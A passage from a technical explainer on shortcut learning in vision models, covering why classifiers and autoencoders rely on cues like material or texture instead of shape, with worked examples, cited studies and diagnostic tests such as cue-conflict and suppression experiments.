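| 25% | 24.3% / 29.0% | 1.7% / 94.1% | 0% / 100% |
| 50% | 15.4% / 55.8% | 0.6% / 98.1% | 0% / 100% |
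| 75% | 8.8% / 74.7% | 0.2% / 99.4% | 0% / 100% |
| 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

Before later training, networks relied more on a texture that had been more reliable so far. The log-odds calculation also predicts this, so the result is little evidence about timing. An effect of timing should remain after all the networks have had the same later training, but very little difference remained after one pass and none after 48 passes.

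Early training had a more noticeable effect in a smaller experiment with handwritten digits. After one pass through the later data, a small convolutional network scored 63.3% on conflict examples if the texture had matched 25% of the time early on, but 3.2% if it had always matched. An attention-based network scored 95.4% and 48.0% respectively. Gradient starvation could explain why the effect of early training lasted longer here. A network that already recognises digits well has little loss left to reduce by learning the texture, whereas the networks in the table had learned the objects poorly. But the experiments also used different pictures and networks, so there could be other explanations.

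Park and colleagues also blurred or otherwise degraded the early images while keeping the texture perfectly reliable. Degrading images is not a substitute for breaking the correlation. In the runs with ten object classes, accuracy on conflict examples was 0% even before the later training.

In another part of the study, the researchers froze encoders that others had trained and fitted only a linear head to images with textures. Accuracy on conflict examples, averaged over seven representations, fell from 56.9% to 11.4% as the texture's match with the label rose from 10% to 100%. This shows that a head can acquire a shortcut even when the representation holds enough information about the object for a different head to do much better. It is not evidence about early learning, because the encoders never changed.

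### Explanations that compete

On the artificial data of Shah and colleagues and of Hermann and colleagues, training favoured the less reliable cue, so reliability cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers disagree about what else is responsible.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference for simple cues to the space of possible networks. Randomly chosen weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones, so training has many more ways to arrive at a simple rule. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work that found this bias in networks with random weights, before training, and traced it to components such as ReLU units. On this view the training method should matter little, but the evidence is mixed. Changing the optimiser made no difference in Pezeshki and colleagues' crescents experiment. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026)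 compared optimisers on several artificial tasks. Several failed in the same way on a task with a lot of irrelevant detail, but on another, where a rare kind of example caused the difficulty, the choice of optimiser made enough difference to close the original gap. The abundance of simple functions can't by itself account for that difference, since the space of functions was the same for every optimiser.

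Another explanation concerns the *margin*, the distance between a classifier's boundary and the nearest training examples. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent on the loss above gradually moves it towards the largest margin. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that this preference for large margins causes reliance on shortcuts even when the intended property predicts the label perfectly. They add that simplicity bias describes only early training and can't explain why the network fails to learn the better cue later.

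Starvation and margins are hard to tell apart by their results. Suppose that material and shape are both always right, but material enters a linear classifier as +3 or −3 and shape as +1 or −1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises the weight on material three times as fast, so material contributes nine tenths of the score. The classifier with the largest margin divides its score in exactly the same way. Either account correctly predicts that it will call a metal mug a pan. (Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear networks, probably because both cues in their data sometimes erred. That fixes one best pair of weights, whatever the scale of the inputs.)

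Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, controlled the margin and found that the preference for the shortcut remained. They conclude that the margin is not the only major cause, and trace shortcuts that come from unequal group sizes to features that dominate the neural tangent kernel. Their analysis covers linear networks, and their experiments extend it to a two-layer network and ResNet-18. A theorem by Shah and colleagues also counts against a simple version of the margin account, because it describes a network that relies on a single-threshold cue even when another cue would give a much larger margin. Pezeshki and colleagues offer a way to reconcile this theorem with the margin account, because a boundary can be far from the examples in a network's internal representation and still be close to them in the input.

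One could also counter starvation directly by penalising very high scores, so that every example keeps influencing training. Pezeshki and colleagues did this on the red and green digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, and accuracy on the reversed test set rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still learned colour, but it also learned shape. The result is weak evidence that starvation caused the original failure, because colour was the more reliable cue in training and the best classifier for those data would also have followed it. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test set to choose the training settings, both for this method and for those they compared it with.

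### Forecasting the winner

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, leave the mechanism aside and predict the outcome from the amount of data. They treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the labels:

total bits = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits to correct its predictions for one label

where N is the number of training examples. A complex rule costs more to describe, but the cost is paid only once. Its advantage in accuracy counts again with every example.

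In the swapped case, shape is right 95% of the time and material 92%. Correcting the shape rule takes 0.29 bits per photograph and correcting the material rule takes 0.40, a difference of about 0.116, or 116 bits over 1,000 photographs. If the shape rule took 500 bits more to describe (an invented figure), the material rule would need fewer bits in total at 1,000 photographs, and the shape rule would need fewer beyond about 4,300. With the shop's actual figures, the material rule takes fewer bits to correct and is probably simpler to describe too, so no amount of data from the same source would shift the preference to shape.

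Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits that had a colour and a small watermark as well as a shape. They estimated how hard each rule was to learn by training networks on data in which only one cue predicted the label and measuring how quickly the networks learned it. From these estimates they predicted how much data it would take for a network trained on all the cues to switch from relying on one cue to relying on another. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across versions of the task.

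Networks used colour when the data set was small and switched to shape when it was larger. But where the watermarks revealed extra information about the label, large data sets led networks to memorise the watermarks and rely less on shape. Real networks also switched gradually, whereas the theory treats each rule as using only one cue.

A developer could make a rough version of this forecast for the mugs by measuring how reliable each cue is in the training data, then training small networks to recognise each cue alone and counting how many examples they need. The shop would need photographs in which material and shape vary separately, and the forecast would cover only the cues the shop had thought to include. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiment with faces, the networks scored 100% when all the cues agreed, but ethnicity, gender and age together could not account for that score. The researchers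 suspected that the networks were using another, unlabelled cue.

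## Checking what an autoencoder keeps and what it discards

A classifier learns a shortcut because a correlated cue helps it predict the labels. An autoencoder is trained without labels, but a classifier built on its representation can still rely on an object's material instead of its shape. The developer then has to find out whether the encoder discarded the shape information or the classifier didn't use it.

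### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose two numbers describe each of the shop's 1,000 photographs. The material number is +3 for ceramic and −3 for metal, and the shape number is +1 for a mug and −1 for a pan. Material gets the larger scale because it affects more pixels, though the 3-to-1 ratio is invented. Both numbers average zero, so their variances (average squared distances from the mean) are 9 and 1. They have the same sign in 950 photographs and opposite signs in 50, which gives a correlation of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

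The simplest autoencoder is linear: its encoder computes weighted sums of the inputs, and its decoder does the same with the representation. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, note that the best such autoencoder performs principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. PCA starts from the covariance matrix, which has the two variances on its diagonal and 3 × 1 × 0.9 = 2.7 in the other two places. Its eigenvalues, the variances along the two directions that PCA finds, are 9.83 and 0.17. The direction with the larger variance, the main component, is (0.956, 0.293), and it carries 98.3% of the total. With a bottleneck of one number, the autoencoder computes

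code = 0.956 × material + 0.293 × shape

copy = (0.956 × code, 0.293 × code)

| Group | Photographs | Input | Code | Copy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramic mugs | 475 | (3, 1) | 3.16 | (3.02, 0.92) | 0.006 |
| Ceramic pans | 25 | (3, −1) | 2.58 | (2.46, 0.75) | 3.36 |
| Metal mugs | 25 | (−3, 1) | −2.58 | (−2.46, −0.75) | 3.36 |
| Metal pans | 475 | (−3, −1) | −3.16 | (−3.02, −0.92) | 0.006 |

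The decoder reconstructs the ceramic pan's shape with the wrong sign, so the output looks more like a mug. The 50 conflict examples account for 97% of the total error. Even so, no other linear autoencoder that encodes each example as one number has a lower average error, because there are so few conflict examples.

A linear head can't separate the mugs from the pans, because the groups run mug, pan, mug, pan from the highest code to the lowest. Any single threshold puts at least one group on the wrong side, so the worst-group accuracy is 0%. A more flexible head could use three thresholds here. But in real photographs the objects within each group would vary, and the gap of 0.58 between ceramic mugs and ceramic pans would probably disappear.

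Adding a second number to the bottleneck removes the error. This number is the input's component along the other direction, (−0.293, 0.956), which is −1.83 for the ceramic pan. Adding −1.83 × (−0.293, 0.956) = (0.54, −1.75) to the earlier copy recovers the original input, (3, −1). A linear head can compute the shape exactly as 0.293 times the first number plus 0.956 times the second.

The head may not do so if it learns from the shop's photographs. The second number has a standard deviation of 0.42, against 3.13 for the first, so gradient descent adjusts the head's weight on the second number much more slowly. If training stops early, the head will mostly follow material. Whitening removes the difference in scale by transforming a representation so that its numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) recommends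 it for this kind of head.

Training on balanced photographs would not fix the one-number autoencoder. With 250 photographs in each group, the correlation is zero, the main component is (1, 0), and the code contains only material. The decoder reconstructs the ceramic pan as (3, 0), with a shape halfway between a pan and a mug. The bottleneck discards the shape whether or not the photographs are balanced, and the correlation only determines what shape the decoder outputs in its place.

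The ordinary photographs also make the one-number code look better than it is. In the shop's 1,000 photographs, the code's sign gives the right category 95% of the time, and the code accounts for 84% of the variance in shape. On the balanced set, it accounts for 1% of the variance in shape.

### Reconstruction and recognition

Real autoencoders have bigger bottlenecks, but they also have more to store. A representation of 64 numbers has to encode the lighting, the background and the object's position as well as its material and shape. It keeps details of shape only if they reduce the reconstruction error more than other information would.

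Balestriero and LeCun tested how much this matters for recognition. From TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs in many categories, they kept only the high-variance directions that explain 90% of the pixel variation. A standard image network trained and tested on the filtered pictures was right 45% of the time. When they instead kept only low-variance directions, which explain 20% of the variation and matter least for a good copy, accuracy was higher, at 55%.

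The mismatch depended on the kind of image. When images had no background, a linear classifier already did well with a representation one fifth the size of the input. The match got worse with more categories, and on TinyImagenet it improved only in proportion to the size of the representation. An autoencoder trained on a shop's photos of mugs is therefore less likely to discard the handles if the mugs were photographed on plain white paper than if they were photographed in a kitchen.

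Balestriero and LeCun also found that autoencoders learn the useful directions last. They proved that early in training, a deep autoencoder with a powerful enough encoder behaves like a linear one, which learns high-variance directions first. In the two-number example, the variances differ by a factor of 56, so the second direction would take roughly 56 times as long to learn. In natural images the variances fall off exponentially, so fine detail can take a very long time to learn. The copies look convincing well before then, so a developer who judges by eye may stop training too soon.

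The reconstruction error is also a poor guide to whether an autoencoder keeps the details a classifier needs. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in that one of each pair was also trained to predict the labels from its representation. The two could reach the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, while a classifier's accuracy on their representations ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The details that help classification take up so little of the image that keeping or dropping them hardly changes the error.

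One popular variant, the *masked autoencoder*, hides patches of the image and learns to fill them in. In the linear case, Balestriero and LeCun showed that masking can make a representation more useful for recognition, whereas adding Gaussian noise to the pixels never does. They cite an improvement from about 50% to 74% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from adding masking to an autoencoder's training. The benefit varied with the data set and the size of the patches, and on a set of handwritten digits most kinds of masking did harm.

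These figures measure ordinary accuracy, not accuracy after a correlation shift. The effect of masking on a shortcut is hard to predict because masking could strengthen either cue. A network needs information about the material to fill in a hidden piece of a mug's wall, and about the shape to fill in a hidden handle.

### Testing the encoder and the head separately

In *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) expected autoencoders to resist shortcuts better than classifiers do. When two cues predict the label equally well, a classifier needs only one of them, but an autoencoder is trained to rebuild the whole picture, which encourages it to store both.

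They compared eight training methods: ordinary supervised training, four autoencoders and three self-supervised methods. The autoencoders were a plain one and three kinds of variational autoencoder, which add a penalty on the representation. The self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) alter an image in two ways, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and train the encoder to give both versions similar representations.

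They trained each encoder on data with a correlated cue, froze it, and trained two linear heads on its representation. The ordinary head learned from the same training data as the encoder. The other head learned from shifted data, in which the correlation was absent or different. If f is the encoder, c_i the ordinary head and c_o the head trained on shifted data, then

head bias: b = acc_o(f, c_o) − acc_o(f, c_i)

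shift sensitivity: s = acc_i(f, c_i) − acc_o(f, c_o)

where acc_i is accuracy on unshifted test data and acc_o is accuracy on shifted test data. Adding the two gives acc_i(f, c_i) − acc_o(f, c_i), the whole drop in accuracy that a user of the ordinary head would see. The head bias is the part of the drop that a better head would recover, and the shift sensitivity is the part that remains.

The table gives accuracy on shifted data, first with the ordinary head and then with the head trained on shifted data. Shi and colleagues reported the second figure and the head bias. The first figure is the second minus the head bias.

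| Data set | Autoencoders | Self-supervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR, photograph half | 50.6% / 79.9% | 51.3% / 86.1% | 50.7% / 51.5% |
| CdSprites, shape | 33.4% / 52.5% | 33.4% / 82.7% | 33.3% / 44.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.2% / 86.9% | 81.0% / 89.8% | 79.4% / 86.8% |
| Camelyon17, complete correlation | 65.1% / 83.1% | 76.8% / 80.9% | 67.5% / 73.4% |
| FMoW, worst group | 15.5% / 22.8% | 22.3% / 29.6% | 28.7% / 35.6% |

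MNIST-CIFAR images join a digit to a photograph, and the two were completely correlated in training. With the ordinary head, all three families did about as well as guessing on the photographs. With the other head, the autoencoders gained 29.3 points and the self-supervised encoders 34.8, but the supervised encoder gained only 0.8. Testing only the ordinary head would have missed this difference between training with and without labels. The supervised encoder had not kept the photograph in a form that a linear head could use. The other encoders had kept much of it, and most of their failure came from the ordinary heads. The autoencoders still lost some information, since their shift sensitivity was 20.0 points.

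CdSprites consists of simple drawn shapes in three categories, and in training each shape had its own colour. Every ordinary head again did no better than chance (33.3%), but this time the autoencoders reached only 52.5% with the better head. Shi and colleagues then varied the correlation between shape and colour in the data that trained the encoders, and the autoencoders' accuracy hardly changed. The correlation therefore can't have caused the low accuracy, just as balancing the photographs did not help in the two-number example. But the bottleneck may not have caused it either, because these autoencoders had 512 numbers to describe a very simple picture. The representation probably contained the shape, but in a form that no weighted sum could recover.

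The supervised encoders, by contrast, lost the shape only when colour and shape were completely correlated. When the correlation was incomplete, the better head recovered the shape perfectly from their representations. So the shop's 50 conflict examples may be enough to make a supervised encoder keep the shape, even if its own head relies on material.

The other two data sets contain real images. Camelyon17 has tissue scans from several hospitals, and the task is to detect cancer. FMoW has satellite pictures from five regions of the world, and the task is to identify the type of building or land use. On Camelyon17, the autoencoders did worst with the ordinary head, but with the better head they roughly matched the supervised encoder. When Shi and colleagues tied the label completely to the hospital in training, the autoencoders scored 83.1% and the supervised encoder scored 73.4%. The supervised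 encoder's result varied by about six points between runs.

On FMoW the autoencoders were the least accurate with either head. They also had the lowest shift sensitivity, 5.0 points compared with 37.7 for supervised training, but only because they scored about 28% before the shift and had little accuracy to lose. Shi and colleagues suspect that the autoencoders used their capacity on fine detail that did not help with the task. This is consistent with Balestriero and LeCun, since low-variance directions can hold useless texture as well as useful detail such as the outline of a handle.

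Whether other studies agree seems to depend on which head they used. Shi and colleagues point out that a 2021 study by Robinson and others, which reached the opposite conclusion about self-supervised methods, did not train a head on shifted data. Park and colleagues' experiment with textures and frozen encoders also suggests that the head alone can be at fault. *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reviews earlier evidence that encoders suffer too. In that work, correlated attributes push networks towards representations of lower effective rank, meaning that the numbers vary in fewer independent directions. Likewise, in the two-number example, the main component carries 90% of the variance when material and shape are unrelated, and 98.3% when their correlation is 0.9.

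### Correlated properties in variational autoencoders

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) turns each image into a range of likely codes instead of a single one. Its loss combines the error of the copy with a penalty for codes that stray from a fixed distribution called the prior. In the usual prior, the numbers in the code are independent of each other. Many researchers hoped this would lead a VAE to *disentangle* its data, storing each property in a separate number. A VAE trained on the shop's photographs would then have one number for material and another for shape, and a developer could ignore the number for material.

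Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved that the independent prior works against this when the properties are correlated. Suppose the VAE did have separate numbers for material and shape. Since the prior treats them as independent, the model would expect ceramic mugs, metal mugs, ceramic pans and metal pans equally often. In the shop's photographs the usual pairings make up 47.5% each and the conflict groups 2.5% each. Describing the photographs with the wrong frequencies costs

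0.95 × log₂(0.475 / 0.25) + 0.05 × log₂(0.025 / 0.25) = 0.71 bits per photograph

A model that mixes the two properties can avoid this penalty. The proof covers properties that vary continuously, such as size, so the calculation for mugs and pans only illustrates the reason.

Träuble and colleagues then trained 4,260 models, using six kinds of VAE designed for disentangling. The training pictures showed simple objects, with two properties deliberately correlated. In one set, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. Of the 180 models trained on the strongest version of this correlation, they show in detail the one that scored best on a common measure of disentanglement. Two of its numbers each combined size and angle. One followed the main line of the correlation, and the other measured smaller departures from that line.

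This is close to what PCA does with material and shape. One number runs from metal pan to ceramic mug, and the other picks out the conflict examples. A model that keeps both numbers loses no information, and Träuble and colleagues observed that their models could still handle combinations of properties outside the training data. But each number the model uses adds to the penalty, so the model may drop the one with the smaller variance. The conflict examples would then be indistinguishable from the rest.

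They found two ways to separate the properties. One uses a small number of labels to correct the representation after training. The other trains on pairs of pictures that differ in only some properties, such as neighbouring frames of a video. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) replaces the independent prior with one based on a causal diagram. It reports a proof that independent priors fail for causally related properties even when the training includes labels. Its method needs at least around 100 labelled examples and at least partial knowledge of the diagram, such as the order in which properties can affect each other.

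Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, changed the requirement of independence itself. If mugs are usually ceramic, an accurate record of shape must tell you something about material. A representation can't satisfy complete independence without losing information about at least one of the two. Funke and colleagues require independence only among examples that share an attribute:

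I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0

Here s₁ and s₂ are the true attributes, z₁ and z₂ are the parts of the representation meant to store them, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Among mugs alone, the shape part should not help predict the material part, though the two may still be correlated across the whole collection.

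They demonstrated the difference with two noisy measurements of two attributes whose correlation was 0.8. Ordinary regression estimated each attribute as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other one, because the correlation helped cancel the noise. It explained 91.9% of the variance in training and 87.6% when the correlation disappeared. Requiring complete independence reduced these figures to 69.8% and 65.0%. With conditional independence, the estimate used only the attribute's own measurement and explained 90.9% in both cases, which was one point less than ordinary regression in training but 3.3 points more after the shift.

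For neural networks, Funke and colleagues take a batch of examples that share one attribute, such as all being mugs, and randomly swap the part of each representation that encodes material. A second network learns to distinguish the shuffled representations from the originals, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. On photographs of faces in which most men smiled and most women did not, the network failed to recognise unsmiling men 49% of the time with ordinary training and 25% of the time with this method.

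The method needs attribute labels for at least part of the data, and it needs conflict examples. If every mug in the data were ceramic, material would not vary among the mugs, so an encoder could store material in both parts and still meet the condition. Funke and colleagues also avoided VAEs in their experiments because the usual VAE loss encourages the complete independence they wanted to avoid.

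### Clever Hans effects without labels

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its master's cues. Researchers use the name for a model that gives right answers for the wrong reasons. In the classic case from image recognition, a classifier recognised horses by a watermark in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) found the same fault in a model that learns what normal examples look like and flags the rest. The model's heat maps gave the watermark high scores and the horse lower ones.

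Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such effects in encoders that others had trained without task labels. They combined 535 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection with 2,597 older ones from a large hospital data set that contained no COVID-19 cases, and trained a classifier on the representation of the encoder PubMedCLIP. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified all the older scans correctly, but its balanced accuracy on the COVID-19 collection was only 75.2%, and there it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative scans.

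To find out why, they used a method that traces the similarity between two representations back to pairs of image regions. PubMedCLIP represented two COVID-19 scans as similar largely because both had writing on them. This analysis used the encoder without any head and did not require knowing which collection a scan came from.

They then examined three general-purpose encoders. With CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with captions, two pictures of garbage trucks came out as similar because of a logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which are trained on altered versions of the same picture, responded to the trucks themselves. With pictures of fish, all three responded to the people holding the fish. When every truck picture had the logo, accuracy with CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. When only fish pictures with people in them remained, it fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and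 from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins. An encoder trained with labels was generally more stable.

This differs from the results of Shi and colleagues on MNIST-CIFAR, where the supervised encoder did worst because the labels were completely correlated with a simple cue. Here the unsupervised training methods themselves made some features more likely to be learned than others. Cropping, for instance, often leaves a person in the middle of both versions of a picture, so an encoder can match them without learning anything about the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the failure more to the training method than to the data. However, their accuracy figures can't fully separate the encoder's effect from the head's, and drops of four to eight points suggest that the encoders had kept a good deal of information about trucks and fish.

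The same study covers *anomaly detection*, in which a model learns from normal examples and gives a high score to anything unusual. The study's simple detector of manufacturing defects compares each new picture, pixel by pixel, with its nearest neighbours among pictures of flawless products. It worked well on five kinds of product, but part of its score came from irrelevant fine-grained patterns in the background. Switching to better software for shrinking the pictures, which smooths such patterns away, raised the share of defects it missed from 4% to 26%. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, also got worse.

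Autoencoders often do the same job as these two detectors, which are of other types. They flag an input if the copy differs too much from the original. In the two-number example, the ceramic pan's error is more than 500 times the ceramic mug's, so an autoencoder used this way would report a good pan as defective. It could also miss a cracked handle that affects only a few pixels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) examined several types of detector and found the effect to be widespread. They attributed it mainly to the detectors' structure, which prevented them from picking up the relevant features however much data they had, and suggested combining different types so that their weaknesses cancel out.

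### A procedure for the shop

The quickest check is to give the autoencoder some metal mugs and ceramic pans and look at the copies. If a metal mug comes back without its handle, or with the long handle of a pan, the autoencoder has lost the shape somewhere between the input and the copy. It helps to compare these with copies of ceramic mugs, because if every mug has a blurred handle, the likely cause is a bottleneck that is too small or training that ended too early.

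The copies give only a first indication of what the encoder keeps. Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022), in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, trained small autoencoders on handwritten digits and then gave them pictures made of random pixels. With a small bottleneck, the copies often looked like digits, and which digits appeared depended on the random starting weights. But the analysis indicated that the representations of the random pictures were quite different from those of real digits. A metal mug is much closer to the training data than random pixels are, but the same thing could happen to it: its representation might differ from those of familiar objects even though the decoder draws something familiar. A correct copy can also mislead, because the decoder may use the representation in ways that a linear head can't, as probably happened with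 CdSprites.

The more reliable check is to train two heads, as Shi and colleagues did. The shop would freeze the encoder and train an ordinary head on its 1,000 photographs. It would train another on a balanced set, for example 100 photographs from each of the four groups, in which material doesn't help to predict the label. It would then test both on a further 400 balanced photographs that neither head has seen. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

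| Ordinary head | Balanced head | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | No sign of a shortcut |
| 55% | 90% | In the head |
| 55% | 72% | Partly in the head, partly in the encoder |
| 55% | 57% | In the encoder, or in how it stores the shape |

With 400 test photographs, each score has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so small differences could be due to chance. A head with 64 weights may also do badly because 400 examples are too few to train it. To check for that, the shop could train another head on the same photographs to predict the material. If that head succeeds, 400 examples are enough, at least for a cue that the encoder stores clearly.

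If the balanced head fails, two more tests can help find the cause. Replacing the linear head with a small non-linear network would show whether the representation still contains the shape in a form that a linear head can't use. Training the same autoencoder again on balanced photographs would show whether the correlation contributed to the missing shape information. If the balanced head does no better on the new encoder, collecting more metal mugs will not help, and the shop needs a larger bottleneck, longer training or a loss function that also uses the labels.

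## Testing with conflicting or suppressed cues

There are two main ways to test whether a classifier relies on a suspected cue. In a conflict test, the developer gives the classifier examples whose cues suggest different labels, such as metal mugs, and records which label it assigns. In a suppression test, the developer weakens or removes one cue and records how much accuracy falls. The two tests often lead to different conclusions, partly because they measure different things.

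### One classifier, two results

The best classifier for the shop's training photographs uses both material and shape, but follows material whenever the two disagree. Painting every object white hides the material, so the classifier uses shape and is right 92% of the time. If the shape is hidden instead, it uses material and is right 95% of the time, the same as when both are visible.

| Photographs | Accuracy |
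|---|---|
| Like the training data | 95% |
| Material hidden | 92% |
| Shape hidden | 95% |
| Conflict examples | 0% |

This classifier performs almost as well when material is suppressed, but it labels every metal mug a pan. The two results are consistent because the classifier can use shape when material is hidden, but material outweighs shape when they conflict.

### The cue-conflict test

The best-known conflict test comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). It was designed for people and for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters. At the time, many researchers believed that CNNs recognise objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

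The test images come from style transfer, which combines two pictures. The software adjusts the pixels of a new image until a trained network's responses to it match those to the first picture in layout and those to the second in overall statistics. One result had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and a standard ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant.

The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. The textures came from 48 pictures, three per category. The animal textures showed skin or fur. Many man-made objects have no distinctive surface, so their textures were pictures of many such objects side by side, such as rows of bottles. Geirhos and colleagues kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They made 1,280 of the 7,680 possible combinations,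 five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The two categories were the same in 80 of these, which left 1,200 images with conflicting shape and texture.

They summarised the answers as

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

where a shape answer names the category of the shape and a texture answer names that of the texture. Answers that name neither drop out. Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

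Simpler experiments had also suggested that the networks relied on texture. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. But their training data had no such pictures, so they might have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation for the style-transfer results, because those images are closer to normal photographs.

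Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the preference depends on the training data. They made a version of ImageNet in which each photograph took on the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%. To check that classifying the new images required shape, they used a BagNet, a network that uses only small patches and can't relate distant parts of an image. With patches 9 pixels wide, its top five predictions included the right label for 70.0% of the ordinary images but only 10.0% of the restyled ones.

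These results made texture bias widely accepted, and the test became the standard way to measure it. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) still uses the same ratio and usually reports its median across the categories.

### Why training on ImageNet favours texture

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether shape is harder than texture for these networks to learn. They trained networks on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. In one set, each image was a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, so the two tasks were equally hard in principle. Both networks they tried learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned the large letter with less time and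 data. The preference for texture therefore had to come mainly from training on ImageNet.

Random cropping during that training was part of the cause. Developers usually show the network a randomly chosen part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it. A small crop of a cat contains fur but rarely the whole outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then returned to random crops and added other changes one after another.

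| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| With crops of at least 64% as well | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| With more frequent distortion and longer training as well | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

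The network learned to rely more on shape than on texture without training on any restyled images, but its ordinary accuracy fell by 5.5 points. One would expect this drop if texture helps to predict ImageNet's labels, for example by distinguishing dog breeds of similar build.

The training objective mattered less. Hermann and colleagues trained encoders without labels, froze the convolutional layers and trained new classifier layers on them. SimCLR gave a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary supervised training. But supervised training with SimCLR's image augmentations gave 40.4%, so the augmentations probably explain the improvement.

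They also found that the networks had kept more shape information than they used. A linear head on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape category of conflict images 77.9% of the time and the texture category 65.6%. In ResNet-50 the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Guessing would give 6.25%. Shape accuracy fell in the layers after that, so part of the preference for texture arose close to the output. A low shape bias therefore doesn't mean the encoder has lost shape information.

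### Taking one cue away

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion about texture. They point out that style transfer copies colour and pieces of outline along with the texture, and spreads them over the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence from the whole image therefore receives far more for the texture category than for the shape category. They also suspect that the silhouette icons people clicked on encouraged them to answer by shape.

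In a control experiment in the original paper, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. People still preferred shape, and the networks preferred texture less strongly than before. This partly supports the criticism, but the images also lacked the objects' inner contours, so the background was not the only change.

Burgert and colleagues suppress one cue in ordinary photographs, rather than putting cues in conflict, and compare accuracy before and after. To check the alterations, they measured how much fine variation and edge structure survived in 800 images. The table gives the average of two measures of each kind, as a share of the original.

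| Alteration | How it works | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | Averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so surfaces become smooth but edges stay | 52% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | Averages all neighbouring pixels | 35% | 66% |
| Patch shuffle | Cuts the image into a 6 × 6 grid and rearranges the squares | 100% | 18% |
| Patch rotation | Leaves the squares in place but rotates each one | 100% | 29% |

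The experiments suppressed colour by converting the images to greyscale or swapping the colour channels. The main experiment used greyscale for colour, a bilateral filter for texture and patch shuffling for shape. It used a 3 × 3 grid to disturb the overall outline (global shape) and a 6 × 6 grid to break up parts as well (local shape). Each patch in the 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 image.

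Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of a photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and chose its category from a list of words instead of icons. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but the second was trained for longer and with more varied image alterations.

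| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

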